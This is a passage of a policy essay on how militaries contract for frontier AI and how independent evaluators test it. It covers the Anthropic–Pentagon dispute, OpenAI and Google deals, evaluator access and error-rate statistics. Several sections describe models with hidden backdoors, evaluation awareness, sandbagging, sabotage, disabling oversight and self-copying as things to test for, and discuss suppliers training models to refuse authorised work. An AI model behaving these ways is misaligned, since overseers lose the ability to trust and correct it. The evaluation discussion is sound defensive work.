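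Developers would resist this clause more than any other. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without its developer and retrain it to drop its refusals. Foreign intelligence services could also steal the weights from the escrow company. A developer might accept release on bankruptcy, when it no longer has a business to protect. Release on refusal would be much worse for the developer, because the military could obtain the model by demanding a use that the developer had already ruled out.

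The Pentagon also has little need for escrow, because a working copy of Claude already sits on the classified network and Anthropic cannot shut it down. If the two fell out, the military would mainly lack a clear legal right to keep using that copy. A licence to run it for, say, 12 months after the contract ends would secure that right without anyone handing over a second set of weights. Neither the licence nor escrow would give the military the next version.

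Step-in rights let a buyer take over a failing service or bring in someone else to run it. In 2018 the British government did something similar with the East Coast rail franchise after its private operator ran into financial trouble, and the same crews kept running the trains. The military could probably step in for an integrator such as Palantir and run the servers and software itself. Stepping in to train a new model would be much harder, since the researchers could resign. Developers would also object to a rival's engineers seeing their code.

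A contract can name a replacement supplier in advance. This helps only if somebody keeps testing the replacement's model on the same work, so the military pays to maintain two models while it uses one. A portability clause makes the switch easier by requiring the current supplier to provide export tools, standard interfaces and documentation. DAU's *Software Acquisition*, guidance from the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers, already tells managers to plan for a move to another contractor or to the government. Developers would lose some hold over the customer but have few other reasons to object. The military can easily move its prompts and records, but prompts that work well with Claude may work badly with Gemini, so testers would have to check the results again.

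Data rights determine who may keep and use what goes into a model and what comes out. Developers would probably let the military own its prompts, the model's answers and the test results, but they would fight over the right to retrain the model. Business Law Today found that the Pentagon's August 2025 guide to intellectual property in AI mentions retraining nine times in fifteen pages but leaves open who would do it. The guide also lists the model's weights among the things that determine the "ability to modify the model's behavior". A developer could reasonably fear that the military would take a tool built to study drone footage and retrain it to pick targets. One compromise is for the developer to retrain the model to an agreed specification. The Pentagon's guidebook also describes access agreements, which let officials inspect technical data in the contractor's own files without taking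 a copy.

CSIS would also set aside money for monitoring and retraining throughout the system's life. The contract would list the signs that trigger a decision on whether to retrain, such as falling accuracy or incident reports from users, and name the person who decides. Developers would welcome the money, but they can't read the prompts on a classified network, so the military or a cleared contractor has to do the monitoring and tell developers enough to fix any problems it finds.

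### Approving new versions quickly

A guarantee of continuity can leave the military with an old model if each replacement takes too long to approve. According to CSIS, the European Defence Agency noted in 2025 that military AI needs updates faster than a full qualification cycle allows. Qualification is the formal testing that clears a system for service.

CSIS proposes a quick requalification route for routine updates, such as retraining a model on fresh data for the same job. Material changes, such as a new architecture, a new operational setting or a different level of risk, would still go through the full cycle. The ministry's Defence AI Centre would publish the criteria, and each programme's technical authority would decide whether an update met them.

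This suits a narrow system, such as a drone-image classifier that the ministry retrains on last month's footage. It suits frontier models less well, because each new version of Claude replaces the old one entirely and so might count as a material change. If officials loosened the criteria to avoid this, they could let through a model that behaves quite differently. Both the supplier and a commander waiting for the update have an interest in calling it routine.

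Sorting updates by how they change the model's behaviour would work better. Testers could give the old and new versions the same military tasks, and order full testing if the new version did worse by more than an agreed margin or refused a task the old one had performed. The supplier would have to declare any refusals it had deliberately added. This would partly address the D.C. Circuit's concern that Anthropic might design a future Claude to refuse authorised work.

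Testing would still miss rare faults. If a new version handles 3,000 test cases without a serious error, testers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about one in 1,000, because a model with that rate would pass all 3,000 about 5% of the time. A tool that wrote 10,000 summaries a day could therefore make up to about ten serious errors daily. The military could keep the old version installed for a few weeks and return to it if analysts reported trouble. This would take extra computing capacity, which is scarce on classified networks, but it would also help if a supplier suddenly withdrew the new version.

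### Contracts that develop in stages

These clauses can help only if a developer wants the contract. Bowne, a military lawyer, argued in his 2023 doctoral thesis that the Pentagon's contract law and buying practices are among the biggest obstacles to attracting commercial AI firms. He drew on social exchange theory, which holds that people stay in a relationship when its rewards outweigh its drawbacks and compare well with the alternatives. His "optimal buyer theory" applies this idea to a firm choosing among customers.

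After surveying AI firms, Bowne held interviews to learn the reasons for their answers. Besides wanting to develop products in stages, the firms wanted contracts they could negotiate and get promptly. He thought the Pentagon could offer such contracts mainly through other transaction agreements, the flexible form it already uses for prototypes.

His evidence shows what firms said they preferred, and he finished before any frontier developer had a model on a classified network. The July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are a later and more direct test. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, obtained through a lawsuit. All four agreements provided for both sides to share information. The Pentagon could brief the companies on missions and threats and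 give them data for testing. The companies would report on their models' performance, forecast risks and join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a hypothetical crisis.

This is close to the relationship Bowne recommended, and all four companies signed. But Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out while negotiating a later amendment to their agreement. Flexible contracts leave terms open, so each new stage gives either side a chance to demand more. That does little harm while both can leave, but by early 2026 the military was relying on Claude. The parties could keep the technical work flexible and still fix the permitted uses and exit terms at the start.

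Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies reporting the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest. The military needs the companies' risk forecasts, but it should have someone else check them.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's agreement allows the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes", with some limits. The models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the military may not use them for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The first version did not specifically mention the records that Amodei worried about. Axios reported that it would have left the Pentagon free to use location, browsing and financial data from brokers. The amendment of 2 March covers "commercially acquired" personal information. OpenAI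 also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

Tillipman points out that the agreement defines its limits by reference to existing law and policy, which leaves the Pentagon to interpret them. The weapons clause, for instance, prohibits only what another rule already forbids. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes can't loosen it. But in the published text, the only dated reference to the Pentagon's weapons directive is in a sentence about testing, and the ban refers only to "Department policy". This matters because Trump told Hegseth in June to update the directive. If an unpublished passage fixes the older version, OpenAI can hold the Pentagon to it. Otherwise, the company may have agreed to accept any changes Hegseth makes.

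The amended surveillance clause covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" monitoring. A tool that summarises foreign messages may also reveal a lot about the Americans who appear in them, and the Pentagon could say it did not intend this. Tillipman suggests either defining domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable by-products or setting up controls for when they occur.

If the Pentagon breaks the terms, OpenAI's stated remedy is to end the contract, but that would come only after the breach and may be difficult to do. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep using it until a replacement was ready.

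OpenAI therefore relies heavily on technical control. It provides its models only through the cloud and runs its own safeguards on them, which it says lets it check that the Pentagon respects the limits. OpenAI presented this as better protection than Anthropic had, but thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* notes that Anthropic's deployment also had custom refusals, monitoring software and embedded engineers. However, Anthropic could not see what its monitoring software recorded, so OpenAI's arrangement is stronger if OpenAI can check classified use.

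The same safeguards could block a lawful request in the middle of an operation, which is what Michael feared Anthropic would do. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* asked why similar restrictions, with stronger enforcement, had become acceptable to the administration. The most likely reason is that the Pentagon kept the power to interpret them. Altman told his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

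The published terms do not settle what happens if OpenAI's safeguards block a lawful use. An amendment dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained, has a section called "System Oversight" that may address this, but the government redacted all of it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) described another contract document that called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon said this was a draft and that the final agreement left the phrase out. A government lawyer had first confirmed that it was the signed version, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard the confirmation. Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon had proposed the wording, so the two sides had already disagreed about refusals.

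Google gave the government more control. It agreed to adjust its safety settings on request and accepted that it had no right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

### One tool under three contracts

Suppose a military command uses a supplier's model to summarise intercepted foreign messages. After a year, the command wants the model to rank the people in those messages by how likely they are to be moving weapons for a militia. Officers will use the ranking to help choose whom to strike. One of the supplier's engineers, who works at the command, hears of the plan and tells the supplier. The supplier objects because it never tested the model for this job and knows that the model sometimes merges two people with similar names. If this happens once in every 200 entries, a ranking of 10,000 people will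 contain about 50 such mistakes.

Under an any-lawful-use clause, the command can start as soon as its lawyers approve. The supplier can send a warning but can't refuse, and without its engineer on site it might never have known. The commander can count on the installed copy, but not on the next version, which the supplier may train to decline such rankings. The clause also doesn't fix the mistaken identities. The laws of war require officers to do what they feasibly can to verify a target, but officers are less likely to catch a fault that nobody has told them about.

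If the contract instead banned mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, as Anthropic's terms did, neither ban would apply, because the messages are foreign and an officer approves each strike. The supplier would be no better off, since its objection concerns a danger that neither side listed when they signed.

The bans can also fail when they seem to apply. If the command adds messages between the militia and several hundred people in the United States, the supplier may call this mass surveillance of Americans, while the command may call it foreign intelligence that incidentally includes some Americans. Nobody can settle the dispute within a week, so the supplier has to accept the use or threaten to withdraw, and the commander again faces losing the model.

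Under a contract with a consultation step, the command has to tell the supplier when it adds a new type of use. The supplier has ten days to object, and an independent evaluator with the right clearances then has 30 days to test the model on the task. After the evaluator reports, the military decides whether to go ahead. The new use can't start until then, but the supplier must keep everything already in service running. A senior official can start the new use early by certifying an emergency in writing.

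In this case the evaluator tests the tool on old messages in which analysts have already identified the people. It confirms the fault and finds that comparing each name with a second database catches nearly all the mistakes. The command adds that check and the supplier drops its objection. The ranking starts up to 40 days late, but the summaries continue throughout and the supplier never has a veto.

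Officials could defeat this procedure by certifying an emergency every time. The contract could make that harder by making each certificate expire after two weeks and requiring that it go to the congressional defence committees. The command could also move from summaries to lists of names and then to rankings without reporting a new use, so the contract would need examples of what counts as a new use.

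The supplier would also want a promise that the government will not penalise it for objecting, but this would be hard to enforce. American courts do not read a contract as giving up the government's sovereign powers unless it does so in unmistakable terms, and a secretary may have no authority to sign away a power that Congress granted. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA, the Pentagon could still designate a supplier that followed every step of the agreed procedure and then trained its next model to refuse the rankings. A written promise would still help the supplier argue in court that the Pentagon was treating a procedure it had agreed to as a threat.

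If the supplier objects to choosing people to kill, however accurate the tool is, the evaluator can't help. The contract can then only arrange an orderly exit, in which the supplier gives notice and the installed copy keeps summarising messages until the named successor takes over. Before they sign, while the supplier can still turn down the work and the military can still choose another model, the two sides should agree whether the command may use that copy for rankings during this period.

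## What independent evaluators need, and what they can show

A contract can send a disputed use to an independent evaluator only if the two sides can find one whose findings both will accept. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had no such evaluator. Michael's memorandum relied on a mistake about Anthropic's access to deployed models, and the Pentagon had little reason to trust the company's correction. Amodei said that current models were too unreliable to run weapons, and officials could suspect that his objection was moral rather than technical. An outsider with access to the classified installation could have found out within days who was able to alter Claude. Measuring whether Claude could safely run a weapon would have taken much longer, but the two sides could at least have agreed on which tasks to test.

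A firm selling an AI model gains by playing down its faults. The officials buying it may not want to hear about faults if they are in a hurry, and may exaggerate them when negotiating terms. Both sides can use an evaluator's report if they believe the evaluator would have reported the opposite result just as readily. Their confidence in this depends on what the evaluator could see, who paid for the work and who could change the report before anyone else read it.

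### How much the evaluator can see

RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers use the same names for three levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, as a customer does. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine the model's inner workings, such as its weights and the calculations behind an answer. Grey-box access lies in between, and might include the reasoning a model writes before it answers or a version with fewer safeguards.

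The tool that ranks people in intercepted messages by how likely they are to be moving weapons might merge two people with similar names. An evaluator with black-box access could count how often this happens. An evaluator who could also read the model's reasoning might notice that the model ignores birthplaces when surnames match, which would suggest a fix. A backdoor of the kind Michael feared would be much harder to find. It does nothing until a particular trigger appears, so black-box tests will probably miss it. White-box access improves the odds of finding it but doesn't guarantee success.

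Deeper access also exposes the developer to greater potential harm. RUSI lists theft of intellectual property, manipulation of the model and weaponisation by adversaries among the dangers, and offers an "Access–Risk Matrix" for weighing them. Its safeguards include giving evaluators only the access and data that a test requires, and ending that access on a fixed date. For example, evaluators might see the ranking tool's answers and reasoning for 30 days but receive no copy of its weights. RUSI also insists that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluations, a rule that would make it harder for developers to use security as an excuse to avoid unwelcome tests.

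*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor has deep, secure access to non-public information, and interviews staff and reads governance records as well as running the model.

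Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 represents the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out that the company had deceived it about something important.

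This matters for the Pentagon's case against Anthropic because officials who fear that a developer has hidden something in its model are in effect asking for AAL-4, which nobody can yet provide for any company. Evaluators can make sabotage harder to hide, but a military that wants frontier AI will still have to trust its suppliers to some degree.

When evaluators test a model also affects what they can find. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss weaknesses in a company's procedures, such as monitoring that covers only some of its internal systems. The military faces much the same limits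 when it tests an installed copy of Claude.

An evaluator can also test the wrong thing. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that testing a model alone may miss the effect of the software around it, and that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Military analysts use Claude through software such as Palantir's. A test of Claude alone could miss a fault in how that software passes messages to it, or report a fault that the software already corrects.

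### Secure rooms, clearances and the mission

Evaluators that hold developers' secrets are targets for attackers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, disclosed two incidents in August. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

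Developers reduce this danger by having evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic gave METR's staff company equipment and desks, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* promises a secure on-site environment. The developer then owns the machines the evaluator uses, and could in principle watch what the evaluator looks at. Evaluators can accept this more easily if they are allowed to describe the restrictions publicly.

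In military work, an evaluator may need access to two secure sites. The developer's offices hold the records of how it trained the ranking tool's model, and a classified network holds the intercepted messages. The evaluator's staff need security clearances to read the messages. In the United States the organisation also needs a facility clearance, which a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor. Anthropic waited 18 months for its facility clearance. A dispute procedure that gives the evaluator 30 days therefore works only if the military has cleared the evaluator long before the dispute. Citizenship rules will exclude some good testers, as they exclude some of the labs' engineers. The military can also withdraw its sponsorship, which gives it some power over an evaluator that is supposed to be independent of both the military and the developer.

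An evaluator with clearance to see the data also has to know what the data are for. Mistaking two people with similar names for one person is a nuisance in a summary, but in a ranking of targets it could kill someone. The evaluator needs to know which mistakes matter most and how carefully officers check the tool's output. It also needs old cases in which analysts have established the right answer. Only the military can supply this information and these cases, and it may have to reveal a good deal about its methods to do so.

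Britain's national security agencies have faced this split in knowledge for some time. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *AI Assurance for UK National Security*, concluded that the agencies must involve industry to keep pace, partly because their own skills and budgets are limited, but that outsourcing can weaken their direct oversight of how a system was built. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* presents a framework for suppliers and agencies to share information about a system and its risks before deployment. This helps when both are candid, but somebody has to check what they wrote when they distrust each other.

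### Who pays, and who can hold back a report

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the rule that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Brundage and colleagues would add compulsory disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want standard terms, so that a company can't seek out a lenient auditor.

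Practice varies. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explained that the company offered to pay all its outside assessors, though never on condition of a particular result. The research nonprofit Transluce is taking no money for its present work at OpenAI, which covers only the computing, equipment and workspace. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is harder to regard as an outsider. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. This looked to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a lot like contract work. (Mowshowitz is the blogger who publishes as thezvi.)

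A defence ministry could pay the evaluator instead. The evaluator would then depend on the ministry rather than the developer, and ministry officials may want the system to pass quickly. The evaluator would be more independent if suppliers and the ministry paid into a common fund and neither chose who did the work. Anthropic set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

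The right to publish has changed quickly. OpenAI's 2025 contracts required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing, which amounts to a veto. Anthropic also had a veto over an earlier METR review, but it cut nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the company's internal report.

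In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access to internal tools, similar to the access its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic compared these staff to the examiners who work inside banks. Under the new terms Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

Anthropic soon used that power on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had removed nothing before it gave up its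 veto, probably because METR had seen far less then that was worth keeping secret.

Heavy redaction is a serious problem for the public, who must take METR's judgement on trust. Cleared military officials could avoid this problem by reading the full report under a confidentiality agreement, since the military doesn't compete with Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, with a shortened version for outsiders and the complete one for boards, executives and sometimes regulators. In a defence evaluation, the military could also classify a finding about Claude so tightly that Anthropic's engineers never learned of the fault. The evaluator therefore needs permission to give the developer at least a description it can use to fix the model.

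#### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its team has six weeks of access, from early December, to a handful of models and selected internal evaluations. OpenAI approves the team's members and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

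OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can complain directly to that committee.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it in conversation only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that.

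Critics focused on the assessors' conversations with employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

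OpenAI's caution about its secrets is understandable, but the rule on conversations probably does more harm than the redactions, because few engineers will share a private doubt about a model if their employer hears about the conversation first.

These deep assessments are also slow. Apollo's took four months, while Hegseth wants newly released models to reach the armed forces within 30 days. Brundage and colleagues propose combining occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, with quick reviews of each major release and automated monitoring in between. A defence buyer could similarly use a recent review of the company while its own testers concentrate on the new model.

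### Tests by governments

Developers voluntarily give CAISI and AISI access to models before release. This can work well for both sides. In 2025, for example, CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But outsiders know little about who can edit or delay the evaluation results. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant evaluators non-public access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

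CAISI is also not neutral in a dispute between the US government and a supplier, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which Lutnick heads. If its testers did praise Fable 5's safeguards in June, as Anthropic says, that is encouraging, because the finding was awkward for Lutnick. AISI has less at stake in an American dispute, but it is a foreign government agency and would need American permission to see classified US work.

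President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added another route, under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release, as WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* explains. National security agencies run a classified process to decide which models qualify and to assess them, mainly for what they can do in cyber attack and defence. The government may also choose "trusted partners" to receive early access, but the order gives it no veto over a release. If these agencies shared their results with the Pentagon's testers, the government could have up to 60 days with a new model before Hegseth's deadline for putting it into use.

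Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access that may extend to source code. It can fine a developer that refuses, and the developer cannot veto its findings. The Office could examine the version of Claude that European businesses use, and might find faults that the military versions share. But the Act's military exemption would stop it from investigating how a European army used the model.

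| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | Who can veto, redact or delay | Does it cover military use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams do | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories | No |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff, different for each assessor | OpenAI can seek redactions and delays | No; the focus is on training and internal use |
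| CAISI and AISI | Models before release, by agreement | Terms mostly unpublished | They test for dangerous abilities, not fitness for a military task |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | Models for up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees | The assessment is classified; the developer decides when to release | Cyber abilities only |
| EU AI Office | Documents and models, on demand | The developer has no veto | Exempt if use is exclusively military |

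These arrangements do not cover how the armed forces use a model. METR could not examine this from Anthropic's offices, because Anthropic itself cannot see the military's prompts. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test Claude on military tasks, but they are not independent, since the Pentagon buys the model and the providers sell it. The military would have to invite an independent evaluator onto its own network to examine a dispute like the one over the ranking tool.

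### What a clean test supports

Suppose a tool makes a serious mistake on a proportion p of its tasks. The chance that it completes n independent tasks without one is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If 300 trials produce no failures, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The true rate may be far below these limits, but the test can't show it.

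One failure raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the testers need roughly 47,000 trials to support the same 1 in 10,000 figure.

Trials of this sort take a lot of skilled labour. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each answer, 30,000 answers take 2,500 hours, or about 15 analysts working full-time for a month. A second AI model could check them much faster, but it will miss some mistakes. If it misses one in five, finding no mistakes in 300 trials supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 1.25%.

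The trials also have to be independent. An evaluator might take 30 intercepted messages and reword each one ten times to get 300 questions. If the model gets either all ten versions of each message right or all ten wrong, the evaluator has effectively run only 30 trials, which can show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. A report that gives the number of questions without explaining where they came from can therefore make the evidence look ten times stronger than it is.

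Some models may recognise a test and behave better than they would in ordinary use, which Apollo Research calls evaluation awareness. A clean result then shows only how the model behaves when it detects a test. Old operational messages and access to the model's reasoning can help, though neither fully solves the problem. The messages look like the tool's normal work, and the reasoning may reveal that the model suspected a test.

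The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to make the tool fail. A militia that learned about the problem with similar names could have its members adopt the names of local farmers. Mistakes that were rare in a random sample would then become common in the cases that mattered. An evaluator therefore has to search deliberately for ways to break the tool, and there is no simple formula for how much searching is enough.

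### Updates and new uses

The 3/n rule applies only to the system tested, on the kind of task used in the test. When the developer replaces the model, strictly speaking the count starts again at zero, because the old trials tested a system the military no longer uses. This holds even though the new version will often be better and the developer may have good reasons to expect that. A change to the integrator's software can have the same effect. If the military adopted six new versions a year and wanted to support a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 for each, it would need about 180,000 trials a year without a failure. In practice, it will have to accept weaker evidence for most uses and save the largest tests for the few in which a mistake could kill someone.

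A new use weakens a test result even when the model stays the same. Suppose a tool handles 300 test messages in Arabic without a failure, which supports a failure rate below 1%. The command then adds messages in Dari, which soon make up a tenth of the total. The original test included no Dari, so it can't rule out that the tool gets every one of those messages wrong. In that unlikely case, the overall failure rate could reach 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%.

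Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For the ranking tool, an evaluator could list the versions of the model and the software around it, the languages and the purpose. If any of these changed, officers would know the result no longer applied, and the contract's rules on retesting would determine what happened next.

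Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they do not yet make standard safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to audits meant to show that a model is safe in general, but a much weaker one to testing whether a tool confuses similar names, since analysts can work out the right answers and count the mistakes. Defence evaluators should start with tests of this kind and report findings about a model's hidden aims with much less confidence.

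### What agencies should ask for

Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, advise American agencies on how to test for the harder problem. They write for Apollo Research, which specialises in such tests and would gain if agencies ordered them. They accept that no test can guarantee that a model is reliable, and compare their approach to a background check, in which the investigator looks for warning signs.

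They would have agencies test whether a model ever tries to disable its oversight, copy itself elsewhere or deliberately underperform. Other tests would cover sabotage, lying, gaming the measure of success, and attempts to gain restricted access or secretly pass on information. Agencies should also test the controls around the model on the assumption that it is trying to evade them.

This work would begin in developmental testing, in a controlled setting while the system is still being prepared. Agencies would then repeat it in operational testing, under realistic conditions, starting with unclassified information and low-risk tasks. If the model behaved worryingly, they would return it to developmental testing before giving it more access.

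Pistillo and Stix advise agencies to write down the results they expect before testing. This is the most useful part of their advice for a buyer and seller who distrust each other. Pentagon programmes can do this in the test and evaluation master plan, which they already draw up in advance. For prototype agreements like those of July 2025, Pistillo and Stix would put the expected results into the contract's measures of success and make the follow-on production contract depend on meeting them.

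If Anthropic and the Pentagon had done this for autonomous weapons, they could have agreed how reliable a model must be for Anthropic's limit to lapse. They might still have failed to agree on a number, but if they had chosen, say, one serious error in 10,000 engagements, both would have known that the model needed to complete about 30,000 trials without a serious error. Neither could have changed the threshold after seeing the results.

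### Too few evaluators for defence

In January 2026 CETaS, the security research centre of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, published the study *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026), which found that various factors were limiting both the supply of assurance services and the demand for them. Imperial College London's *CSEP Cross-Institutional Partnerships*, an account of the study's early findings, reported that organisations in the sector widely recognised the need for assurance but varied greatly in how developed their own practice was.

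Many people in defence still see assurance as a cause of delay. techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, which cites CETaS's research on this point, argues that early assurance makes rapid deployment easier to sustain and defend. It adds that a buyer who cannot describe a model's failures has to rely on the vendor to do so. The argument for early assurance is right about systems that stay in use for years, but a programme manager with a deadline this quarter may reasonably see only the delay. Promoting the benefits of assurance is therefore unlikely to create much demand unless the ministry also sets aside money and time for it.

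A shortage of qualified people limits the supply of AI assurance. According to a government summary reproduced by Wired-Gov, assurance firms struggle to find staff who combine knowledge of machine learning with law, ethics, governance and standards, and nobody is sure which combination of skills the work requires. For defence work, staff also need security clearance and some understanding of military operations.

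The wider British market for AI assurance is growing fast from a small base. Specialised firms contributed about £360 million to the economy, according to BCS's *What is AI assurance*, and an analysis in 2023 had found only 17 of them. The whole market could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035, but that projection assumes that efforts to raise both supply and demand succeed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) planned joint research with AISI and an online platform to help buyers find assurance services. The market figures cover all sectors, so we can infer little from them about how many firms could test a frontier model on a secret network.

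In defence, a small firm would also have to pay for cleared staff and secure premises before it could do any classified testing. It won't do so without a reasonable prospect of contracts, but officials have little reason to write independent testing into their programmes if they see no cleared firms. The ministry is better placed than the firms to break this deadlock. It could sponsor clearances for several evaluators and guarantee each a minimum amount of work a year, though it would sometimes pay for capacity it did not use. CSIS also wants Britain to build up trusted third-party assurance for defence. Certification might help buyers choose among the firms, and an existing British test facility, the AI Model Arena, might reduce the cost of comparing models.

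### Whether a use is right

Testing cannot resolve moral disagreements over how governments use AI. No test result could answer Anthropic's moral objection to mass surveillance, and many people oppose autonomous weapons for reasons unrelated to error rates. Evaluators have no special authority on these questions, and neither governments nor AI firms should expect evaluators to settle them.

But the two sides also disagreed about facts, and moral arguments depend partly on facts. Testers can investigate whether Claude was reliable enough to choose targets, and whether a tool for summarising foreign messages also produces detailed records on Americans, as Amodei feared such tools might. Answering the second question would narrow the disagreement without ending it. If an evaluator found that the tool did produce such records, the Pentagon could no longer describe this as a remote possibility.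 If the evaluator found almost none, Anthropic would have less reason to refuse.

Officials who answer for the use of force, not testers, should decide how many mistakes are acceptable, within the law, and put that threshold in the test plan. A failure rate of 1% may be fine for predicting which spare parts a squadron will need, but it is appalling in a list of people to kill. Comparing the tool with human analysts helps but doesn't settle the threshold, because an official could still think that a machine should do much better than a person before the military relies on it. If officials leave the decision to the evaluator, its staff will in effect be making military policy, which is what Michael accused Anthropic of doing.

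A good result can also make a doubtful use look respectable. An officer who reads that the ranking tool passed independent testing may take this as approval of the strikes, even though the evaluator only counted how often the tool confused names. The evaluator should state at the top of its report which use it tested and that it took no view on whether the military should go ahead.

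## What standards bodies and shared test facilities can do

Whoever tests a tool that ranks people in intercepted messages has to choose the messages, write the prompts and decide what counts as a mistake. The side that dislikes the result can object to any of these choices. A technical standard is a written agreement on such choices, made before anyone knows the result. When the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether Claude was reliable enough to run weapons, they had no such standard for judging it. They had "no shared basis for resolving that disagreement", according to techUK's article on assurance.

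### How a standard comes to bind a supplier

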